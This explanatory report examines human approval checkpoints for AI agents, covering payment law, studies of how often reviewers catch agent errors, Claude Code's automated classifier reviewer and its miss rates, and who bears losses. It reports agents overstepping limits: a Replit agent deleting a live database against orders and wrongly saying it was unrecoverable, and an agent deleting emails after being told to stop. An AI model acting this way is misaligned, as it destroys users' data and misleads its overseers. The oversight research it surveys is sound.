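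For online payments, the law also ties her approval to the transaction. Technical standards from 2018 require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. This is like the frozen copy in a well-built checkpoint, but it covers only two fields. It would stop a fraudster who swapped the payee, but not the flight on the wrong weekend, since the family would be paying the right airline the right amount.

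Banks may skip the check in several cases:

- an online payment of up to €30, until the payments since the last check exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses
- a payment to someone on the payer's own list of trusted payees
- later payments in a series with the same payee and amount
- an online payment that the bank or card processor rates as low-risk, up to as much as €500 if its fraud rate is low enough

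An agent could therefore reorder coffee filters at €15 a time and involve its user only occasionally. The standards also allow one approval for a batch of payments, with a code tied to the total and the named payees. A restaurant manager could approve 40 supply orders this way.

An agent that searches for something to buy is a harder case. When the family authorises a maximum of $2,800 and two possible airlines, it hasn't fixed the amount or the payee, so its approval doesn't meet the standard for a particular payment. The law allows payments that a merchant starts, such as a variable subscription, if the customer authenticated the original permission. But that permission normally covers one merchant, and the family doesn't yet know which airline will have the better fare. On a plain reading, the bank would have to ask the family again when the agent found a flight, unless an exemption applied.

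The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU and now plans to replace them. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites a review that found the technical standards had reduced fraud but caused "burdensome frictions" for customers. The government has committed to begin revoking the authentication regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more outcomes-based rules. The government also asked whether the law on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needs updating for AI agents. Firms had until 6 October 2026 to respond, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026).

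In a comment quoted in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the existing requirements as "designed for human-initiated payments" and poorly suited to an agent that makes many transactions. A looser rule could let a user authenticate a set of limits once. But a stolen approval is nearly useless under the existing requirements because it is tied to one exact payment, so a new rule would need some other protection, such as the agent's own key in AP2's open mandates. Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury wants work on verifying agents' identities, on authentication between machines and on who is accountable when agents transact.

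### What one tap would satisfy

None of these rules sets a minimum review time. They differ in what the person must know, when she must act, what she can change and what record remains.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Power to change the result | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Enough to vouch for the law and the facts | Before filing, after a reasonable inquiry | Can rewrite the paper or refuse to file it | The signed filing |
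| US tax return | The contents of the return | Before filing | Can correct the return or refuse to sign | The signed declaration |
| SB 1120 | The patient's case and the relevant medicine | Before any refusal, within set deadlines | Makes the decision herself | The refusal names the professional responsible |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to weigh up the recommendation | Before the decision, or on request where automation is allowed | Authority to reject the recommendation | The company must be able to show that it complied |
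| UK rules for most organisations | The system's logic and limits, and the relevant data | Before each decision applies | Authority to alter it | A record of her involvement, under the draft guidance |
| California privacy rules | How to interpret the output, plus other relevant information | While making the decision | Authority to make or change it | None required by the definition of involvement |
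| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits | While the system is in use | Can override, reverse or stop it | The system's logs |
| EU payment authentication | The amount and the payee | At payment, unless an exemption applies | Can only accept or refuse | An authentication record tied to both |

A person who sees an accurate summary and taps Approve without thinking about it satisfies the payment rules if she also scans her face on her registered phone. The rules require that she see the amount and the payee, but not that she consider them. Her approval would also satisfy the British test for the intelligence services.

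If someone taps to approve a court filing or tax return without checking it, the signature would be valid, but she would have broken her duty to inquire or made a false declaration. In these cases a careless approval is worse for her than no approval, because a court merely strikes out an unsigned motion.

A careless tap to approve a decision about another person generally doesn't count as human review. Under SB 1120, a refusal of treatment approved this way would be unlawful. Under the GDPR, the decision would be treated as automated, and so prohibited unless an exception applied. Britain and California would also treat it as automated, but the company could usually still make it by following their rules for automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act wouldn't normally require a person to approve the decision, but for a face match it would require two people to have actually checked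 the result.

The payment rules mainly protect the approver, whose money is at stake, and her bank. SB 1120 and the rules on automated decisions protect patients, borrowers and job applicants, most of whom never meet the approver. Rule 11 protects the court and the other side, who would otherwise waste time on made-up cases. The tax declaration protects the government's revenue.

Who bears the legal duty affects how much an approver should worry about blame. If a hiring manager clicks through a list of rejections, data protection law puts the main duty on her employer, which decided how many applications to give her and what to show her. Rule 11 puts the duty on the lawyer herself. Blaming the lawyer is easier to defend than blaming the bookkeeper whose screen hid a changed bank account, because the lawyer can look up every cited case and refuse to file. But a junior lawyer with 40 filings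 due by five o'clock is closer to the bookkeeper's position. The rule partly allows for this by normally making a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' breaches.

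## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Defenders of checkpoints claim that approval corrects errors. A junior lawyer with 40 filings due by five o'clock could look up every case her agent cites, but being able to check doesn't show how many invented cases she would find. Researchers can test the claim by giving people wrong proposals and counting how many they stop.

For a person to catch an error, it must be visible on the screen, and the person must look at it, understand that it is wrong, and be willing and able to refuse. The bookkeeper whose screen hid the changed bank account could not have caught the error, however careful she was. A parent may read "14 June" on a booking without realising that the school holiday doesn't begin until the 21st. A clerk whose manager complains about every late payment may understand the problem and approve the payment anyway.

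### Advice that is usually right

Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The 80 volunteers were students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), and those who had only the flight instruments did better than those who also had the computer.

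Psychologists divide the mistakes people make when relying on automation into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the computer did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the computer's advice despite contradictory information. Skitka and colleagues found in one experiment that two-person crews made both types of error as often as people working alone, so a company can't assume that a second approver will catch what the first one misses. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

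Experts also follow bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

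*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, their scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

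Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis, "When combinations of humans and AI are useful". On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to improve results when the people were better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. So a reviewer who is worse at a task than the agent may make the results worse.

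However, most of these experiments asked people to give their own answer after seeing the AI's. At a checkpoint, the agent has already chosen an action, and approving it leads to the same result as having no reviewer. The reviewer can make the result worse only by rejecting a good proposal or changing it.

### Where a catch breaks down

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found both benefits and harm when people could change what an agent did. In the study, 248 people recruited online supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

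When the task was to set an alarm, the agent's plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. On a travel task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

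One task was a currency exchange that needed two transactions. The plan combined both into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit this plan said they trusted it, but none of them got the right result. Some of them approved every action, but the missing transaction never came up for approval.

The agent in that study ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, so we can learn little about current agents from its success rates. People's difficulty in catching mistakes has persisted. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills an agent that wrote short programs. Some programs were correct, some failed a visible test, and some passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

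Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by reading and editing the code.

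Nearly everyone did some checking, but many didn't know what to check. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance was zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

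Participants also usually didn't realize they had missed something. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some working developers use a similar shortcut, treating passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

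Steps that seem sensible can mislead people who supervise web agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company used a web agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

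One participant in the first study asked the agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but there were only two. If the summary shown to an approver is wrong or has been manipulated, even careful reading may not reveal the problem.

### Willingness to refuse

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American participants who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. She described each of the agent's 18 actions to them in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had assigned, and seven went beyond them.

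The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Most (88%) let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it buy $12 travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet or read private messages, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan counts all seven unrequested actions as overreach, but approving one was not always a mistake. Someone may understand that she didn't ask for the phone call and still be glad the agent offered to make it. Excluding the phone call, the blocking rate rises to 68%. That is still low for actions such as reading private messages, unless a third of people don't mind them.

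Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether the agent could act freely, had to ask first or could never act. These participants blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions as they arose, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Setting a rule may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. The result is a problem for supporters of advance authorisation, who expect people to think more carefully when they set limits once.

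### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how people use checkpoints. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

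These figures, like the override rates that IMDA suggests tracking, don't by themselves show that people have stopped paying attention. If 98% of an agent's proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to say no. But a user who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent is trying to do.

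Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people were reading approval requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the system replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

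This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, but it has weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own files to lose. People who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the fall. Anthropic had a reason to want the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer.

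Research on browser warnings gives some independent support. In "Alice in Warningland" (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of warnings about malicious sites. Firefox users clicked through a third of the insecure-connection warnings, possibly in part because Firefox could remember an exception and so showed fewer repeats. People don't ignore every warning, but they may learn to ignore one that keeps appearing when no harm follows.

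Habituation can start quickly. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same security warning. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target object in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. This may help explain why Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of mostly routine ones. Real agents rarely make consequential errors, so experiments with many errors probably overestimate how well reviewers catch them. As agents make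 fewer errors, people may catch a smaller share of them.

### Users who turn the checkpoint off

Many Claude Code users have stopped approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to the summary *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

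Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports. That could be a sensible use of their attention, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion, and the figures don't show how many errors these users caught. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also cautions that users had to approve every action by default, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to give the agent more independence as they learned what it could do.

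Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. If people find approval requests annoying enough to turn off, the requests can't catch mistakes for them, even if they work well for people who keep them on.

### Three incidents

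In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him he could not restore the data.

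Lemkin had asked for a checkpoint, but only through an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. Nothing outside the agent stopped the command from running, and nobody approved the deletion. An enforced checkpoint might have prevented it, but only if the approval screen had made the consequence clear. In its message afterwards, the agent reportedly named a standard command for updating a database's structure, which a non-programmer could easily take for routine maintenance. A warning that the command would erase live customer records would have been much harder to misunderstand.

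Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation protects users even when they approve the wrong command.

Yan describes a similar failure involving a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Again, no checkpoint enforced the instruction, and she had approved none of the deletions. An approval step would very probably have prevented this harm, because she objected once she saw what was happening. The agent could have shown her the whole list of messages to delete, since separate requests might have led her to start approving them without reading.

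*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, examined 42 cases in which a relatively closely supervised agent caused trouble and an attempt to intervene failed. In 25 of them, the agent continued its mistaken actions, or made them worse, after the user objected. To work, a stop control has to act on the agent from outside, as the missing payment token does in ChatGPT Wallet.

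Approval would probably have done little to prevent an incident involving Lovable, another company whose agent builds apps from descriptions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that the agent wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorised users and admitted everyone else. No step in building or publishing the apps caught the error. More than 170 apps went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

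Publishing an app on Lovable normally takes a person's click, so a person did act in these cases, but the click wasn't designed as a check on the code. The error was in the code, and many of Lovable's customers use the service because they can't write code, so another approval button wouldn't have helped them find it. An automated test that tried to log in as an unauthorised user could have found the flaw.

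These incidents can't show how often checkpoints work, since a user who refuses a bad command rarely makes the news. They do show that an agent can fail whether or not someone approved the action, and that the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

### Software that reviews the agent

Since August 2026, Claude Code has defaulted to "auto mode" on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks each risky action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it.

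The classifier runs a quick first check that blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check then reviews anything the first one flagged. In tests of the original version, the first check alone missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

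| Reviewer and test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People: one planted dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 86% | – |
| Auto mode: the same commands | 11% | – |
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Auto mode: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.4% of the same actions |
| Auto mode: attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |
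| Auto mode: an outside test with 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | – |
| People: Yan's 18 actions in plain language | 40% | 6% |

The 81% comes from a stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The requests in the test left it unclear what the agent had permission to change. Many risky changes got through because the agent made them by editing files in the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The test was deliberately hard, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it shows that a reviewer can do very well on clear-cut dangers and badly when the user's instructions are vague, which is when a checkpoint would be most useful.

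Anthropic found a similar weakness in the 17% of real actions that the classifier missed. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it may overwrite the project's history. A user who is asked to approve the action herself doesn't have to guess whether she consents. An automated reviewer can take over catching errors, but its approval is not the user's consent.

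Auto mode caught far more clear dangers than people did. In the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

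A false alarm rate of 0.4% can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Claude Code usually looks for a safer route after a block, so most false alarms cause little disruption. If the 48 blocked actions went to a person for review instead, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every action. She would have far fewer actions to review and more reason to check each one carefully.

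That arrangement is promising, but it did not help people block more unrequested actions in Yan's experiment. Her third group reviewed only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which were 10 of the 18 and included all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 60% in the group that reviewed everything. However, 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to matter, so a fair test would need to run for hours or weeks.

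### What raises the catch rate

Practice with feedback has some of the best results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed before giving them three more. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

A recent visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous program had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, a deployer could keep reviewers alert by planting occasional errors and telling them afterwards what they missed. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

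Making people form their own view first can reduce their reliance on wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs such as asking people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. An agent could ask a traveller to enter her departure date before it shows her the booking, and software could then compare the two dates. This extra step would be reasonable for a non-refundable flight but tiresome for a small purchase such as coffee filters.

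How an AI system explains itself also affects whether people catch its mistakes. In a 2026 study reported in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors often use such lists. This seems to conflict with the web-agent studies, where a reasonable series of steps gave people false confidence. But a radiologist can check each step against the scan, while someone reading an agent's log often can't see whether the agent did what the log describes.

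A clearer display can even make people more confident in the wrong answers they accept. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% with a flowchart of its steps. The researchers then improved the checklist, linked it to the agent's full log and tested it on 12 new people. They found errors faster with it than with the ordinary log, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new display and 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks may have reassured people even when the agent had ticked a requirement wrongly.

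Many of these experiments were short (Yan's took about 11 minutes on average), and nearly all involved small groups, invented tasks or other people's files. None measured how well people check purchases made with their own money over several months. People might catch more mistakes in that setting because they care more about their own money, or fewer because they see many more approval requests. The catch rate affects when an agent should ask, since a check on the $800 booking is worth a dollar of the user's time at a 13.6% catch rate but not at 5%.

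Companies that run payment checkpoints could measure this without planting fraudulent purchases. A few days after each purchase, they could ask a random sample of users whether the agent had bought the right thing, and compare the errors users approved with those they stopped. They would also need to ask about refusals, because a user who wrongly rejects a good fare never complains about it.

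## Who bears the loss, with and without an approval

Even a careful reviewer will miss some of an agent's mistakes, and someone has to pay for them. An approval helps to prove that a customer authorised a purchase, but whether she gets her money back often depends more on how the agent paid, whether she had given it her login, and whether the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

### Payments from a bank account

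In the United States, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. A transfer is unauthorised only if all of these are true:

- someone other than the consumer made it
- that person had no actual authority to make it
- the consumer got no benefit from it

A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50. If the dispute goes to court, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

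An exception applies to consumers who hand over an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account. Any transfer by the person who received it counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or co-worker who goes further than the consumer allowed. A mother who lends her son a debit card to buy a $30 shirt bears the loss if he spends $300.

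Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the position between customer and bank "largely settled", but the Consumer Bankers Association writes that federal protections have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. The association also thinks consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, while Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that they may have to cover them.

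One argument against Goodwin's view is that an AI agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A customer who gave her card details to an agent could therefore argue that she never gave them to a person, so the exception doesn't apply.

But the word "person" also appears in the definition of an unauthorised transfer. If the agent isn't a person, then no person other than the customer made the transfer, and her claim fails whether or not the exception applies. US contract law supports this reading, since it treats a program as its user's tool. She could answer that the company behind the agent made the transfer and that a company is a person, but she gave that company her card details, so the exception would apply. She seems to bear the loss under either argument.

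She is in a much better position if a thief made the payment. If a hacker steals her login from the agent's provider and empties her account, the transfer should count as unauthorised, because she never gave the hacker anything. Prompt injection is again harder to classify, because she would say that the attacker made the transfer through the agent, while the bank would say that the agent she let into her account made it.

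Lande raises other questions with the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. One is whether the customer received a benefit, which would be hard to deny if she ate some of them. Another is whether someone tricked her into handing over her card details by promising that the agent would never make such a purchase. That argument would succeed only if the provider had lied to her, since software can make a mistake without anyone committing fraud. Banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer, but that probably doesn't help her either, because the bank sent the amount in the order.

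Under the exception for access devices, only notice to the bank ends the consumer's responsibility. If she taps Reject and a faulty agent pays anyway, her refusal is good evidence against the agent's provider. But it may not help her claim against the bank, so she should call the bank as soon as an agent makes a payment she rejected.

An agent that never holds an access device largely avoids this problem. A ChatGPT Wallet user, for example, has not handed over anything that works for other purchases. If someone made a second charge, the user could fairly argue that she never gave anyone the means to make it.

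### Payments by credit card

Regulation Z also limits a credit card user's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but its test of authority is broader. A purchase is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and the official commentary again makes cardholders responsible when someone they trusted with a card overspends. Chase's card agreement similarly makes a customer responsible for anyone she permits to use the account, and requires her to tell the bank if she wants them to stop.

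Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe, so a limit the seller can see protects the cardholder better than a private one. Suppose a family's mandate allows only flights on 19 June and the airline's system receives a copy. The airline could hardly claim that it thought the agent was authorized to buy a seat on 12 June. If the family had typed the date only into the agent's chat window, the airline would have no reason to doubt the order.

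Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She generally has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge. This right helps if a seller sends the wrong item or nothing at all, but it helps less if the agent ordered the wrong thing, because the seller delivered what was ordered. A shopper who wanted one mug but received the 100 her agent ordered would have to show that she never agreed to buy 100.

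Many customers will dispute the charge anyway. Goodwin expects some who dislike what an agent chose to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the card issuer investigates and credits the customer, the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. A merchant with too many disputes can also face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large merchants can use their contracts to pass the risk to the agent's provider, but a small shop probably lacks the bargaining power to do so.

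Regulation E has no equivalent right to dispute a purchase because the goods were wrong. The card networks partly fill this gap, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that they voluntarily promise cardholders no liability for unauthorised transactions and give them extra rights to reverse a charge. The association worries that agents looking for lower costs will pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), that may lack these protections. A user could then approve the correct product and price and still lose rights she would have had with a credit card. An approval screen should therefore show the payment method as prominently as the price.

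American Express goes further than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, describes it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. This protection fills a gap in Regulation Z, because a mistaken purchase by an agent the customer authorised is usually not unauthorised use. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs a card network and also issues many of its own cards. The protection's value depends on what counts as incorrect. A flight booked for the wrong date clearly does, but a hotel that disappoints the customer because it is 40 minutes from the beach may not.

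Kiplinger also passes on advice to give an agent its own account with a limited balance, which caps the loss whether or not a payment is judged to be authorised.

### Payments by companies

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, governs most of their electronic transfers and also covers wire transfers. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. The customer must then honour even a payment order that nobody at the company authorised, provided that:

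1. the procedure was commercially reasonable
2. the bank followed it and acted in good faith
3. the bank obeyed any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricted which orders it could accept

The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had trusted with its payments or someone who got access through its systems. A company whose agent sent the order would struggle to prove that.

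A business that declines a human approval step can have to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a bank offered a Missouri company "dual control", under which one employee creates a wire transfer and another must approve it. The company declined, partly because it often had only one suitable employee in the office. Hackers later used an employee's login to send $440,000 to Cyprus. A federal appeals court held that the company had to bear the loss because the bank had offered a reasonable procedure and the company had turned it down.

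The result could have been different if the company had accepted dual control and the bank had ignored it. An approval step therefore protects a business best when its bank has agreed to enforce it. A step that exists only in the business's own agent software may stop a bad payment, but it does not limit which orders the bank can rely on. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) binds small businesses to instructions "whether authorized or unauthorized" if the bank followed its procedures and had no earlier warning of misuse.

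British law treats the bookkeeper's £8,000 differently. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a low turnover. If her employer is that small, her approval does not defeat the claim, since the scheme exists for payments that people approved by mistake. Her approval may even help, because the rule is written for cases where someone was deceived. If the agent had paid the fraudster without her, the bank might argue that the fraudster had deceived only a program.

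### The banks' new terms

In October 2026 several large US banks stopped relying on the general rules and began blocking agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read account balances.

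Bank of America plans to keep its limits on AI agents' access to accounts until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

Banks have another reason to keep agents out: an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on the non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Requiring a person to approve every transfer would slow such transfers as well as prevent errors.

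Other measures leave the loss with customers whose agents gain access anyway. Bank of America emailed customers in October to warn that, subject to consumer protection law, they could be responsible if they gave an agent access (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Until a customer notifies the bank, its online agreement makes her responsible for "another person" who uses her login, even if that person exceeds her instructions. The wording closely follows Regulation E, and it is just as unclear whether "person" includes a program.

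JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require an AI agent to identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. Under those terms, whoever uses the agent is responsible if it misreads instructions or exceeds its authority. PNC and Citizens have reportedly adopted terms that also put responsibility on the customer.

The online agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November has the most detailed clause. If a customer gives an outside agent her login or otherwise lets it into her account, Citi treats whatever the agent does there as authorised by her. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent acted against her instructions. If the agent leaks her login and a stranger uses it to make payments, Citi treats those as authorised too. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

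Under this clause, customers who use an outside agent get the same protection from Citi whether they approved each payment, gave the agent a budget or told it not to pay at all.

Citi can't enforce these terms against a consumer where they conflict with Regulation E. Under the official commentary, a bank's contract can't make a consumer liable for more than the regulation allows, and carelessness with a password doesn't increase her liability. The clause on leaked logins is the most doubtful, because the customer never gave her login to the stranger who used it. The clause on the agent's errors is safer for Citi, because it makes an exception for applicable law and is much the same as Regulation E. Regulation E doesn't protect business customers, so both clauses may well bind them.

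Banks would have less need for these clauses if the law between customer and bank were as settled as Goodwin thinks. According to Albu, officials also believe the law may need clarifying. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts.

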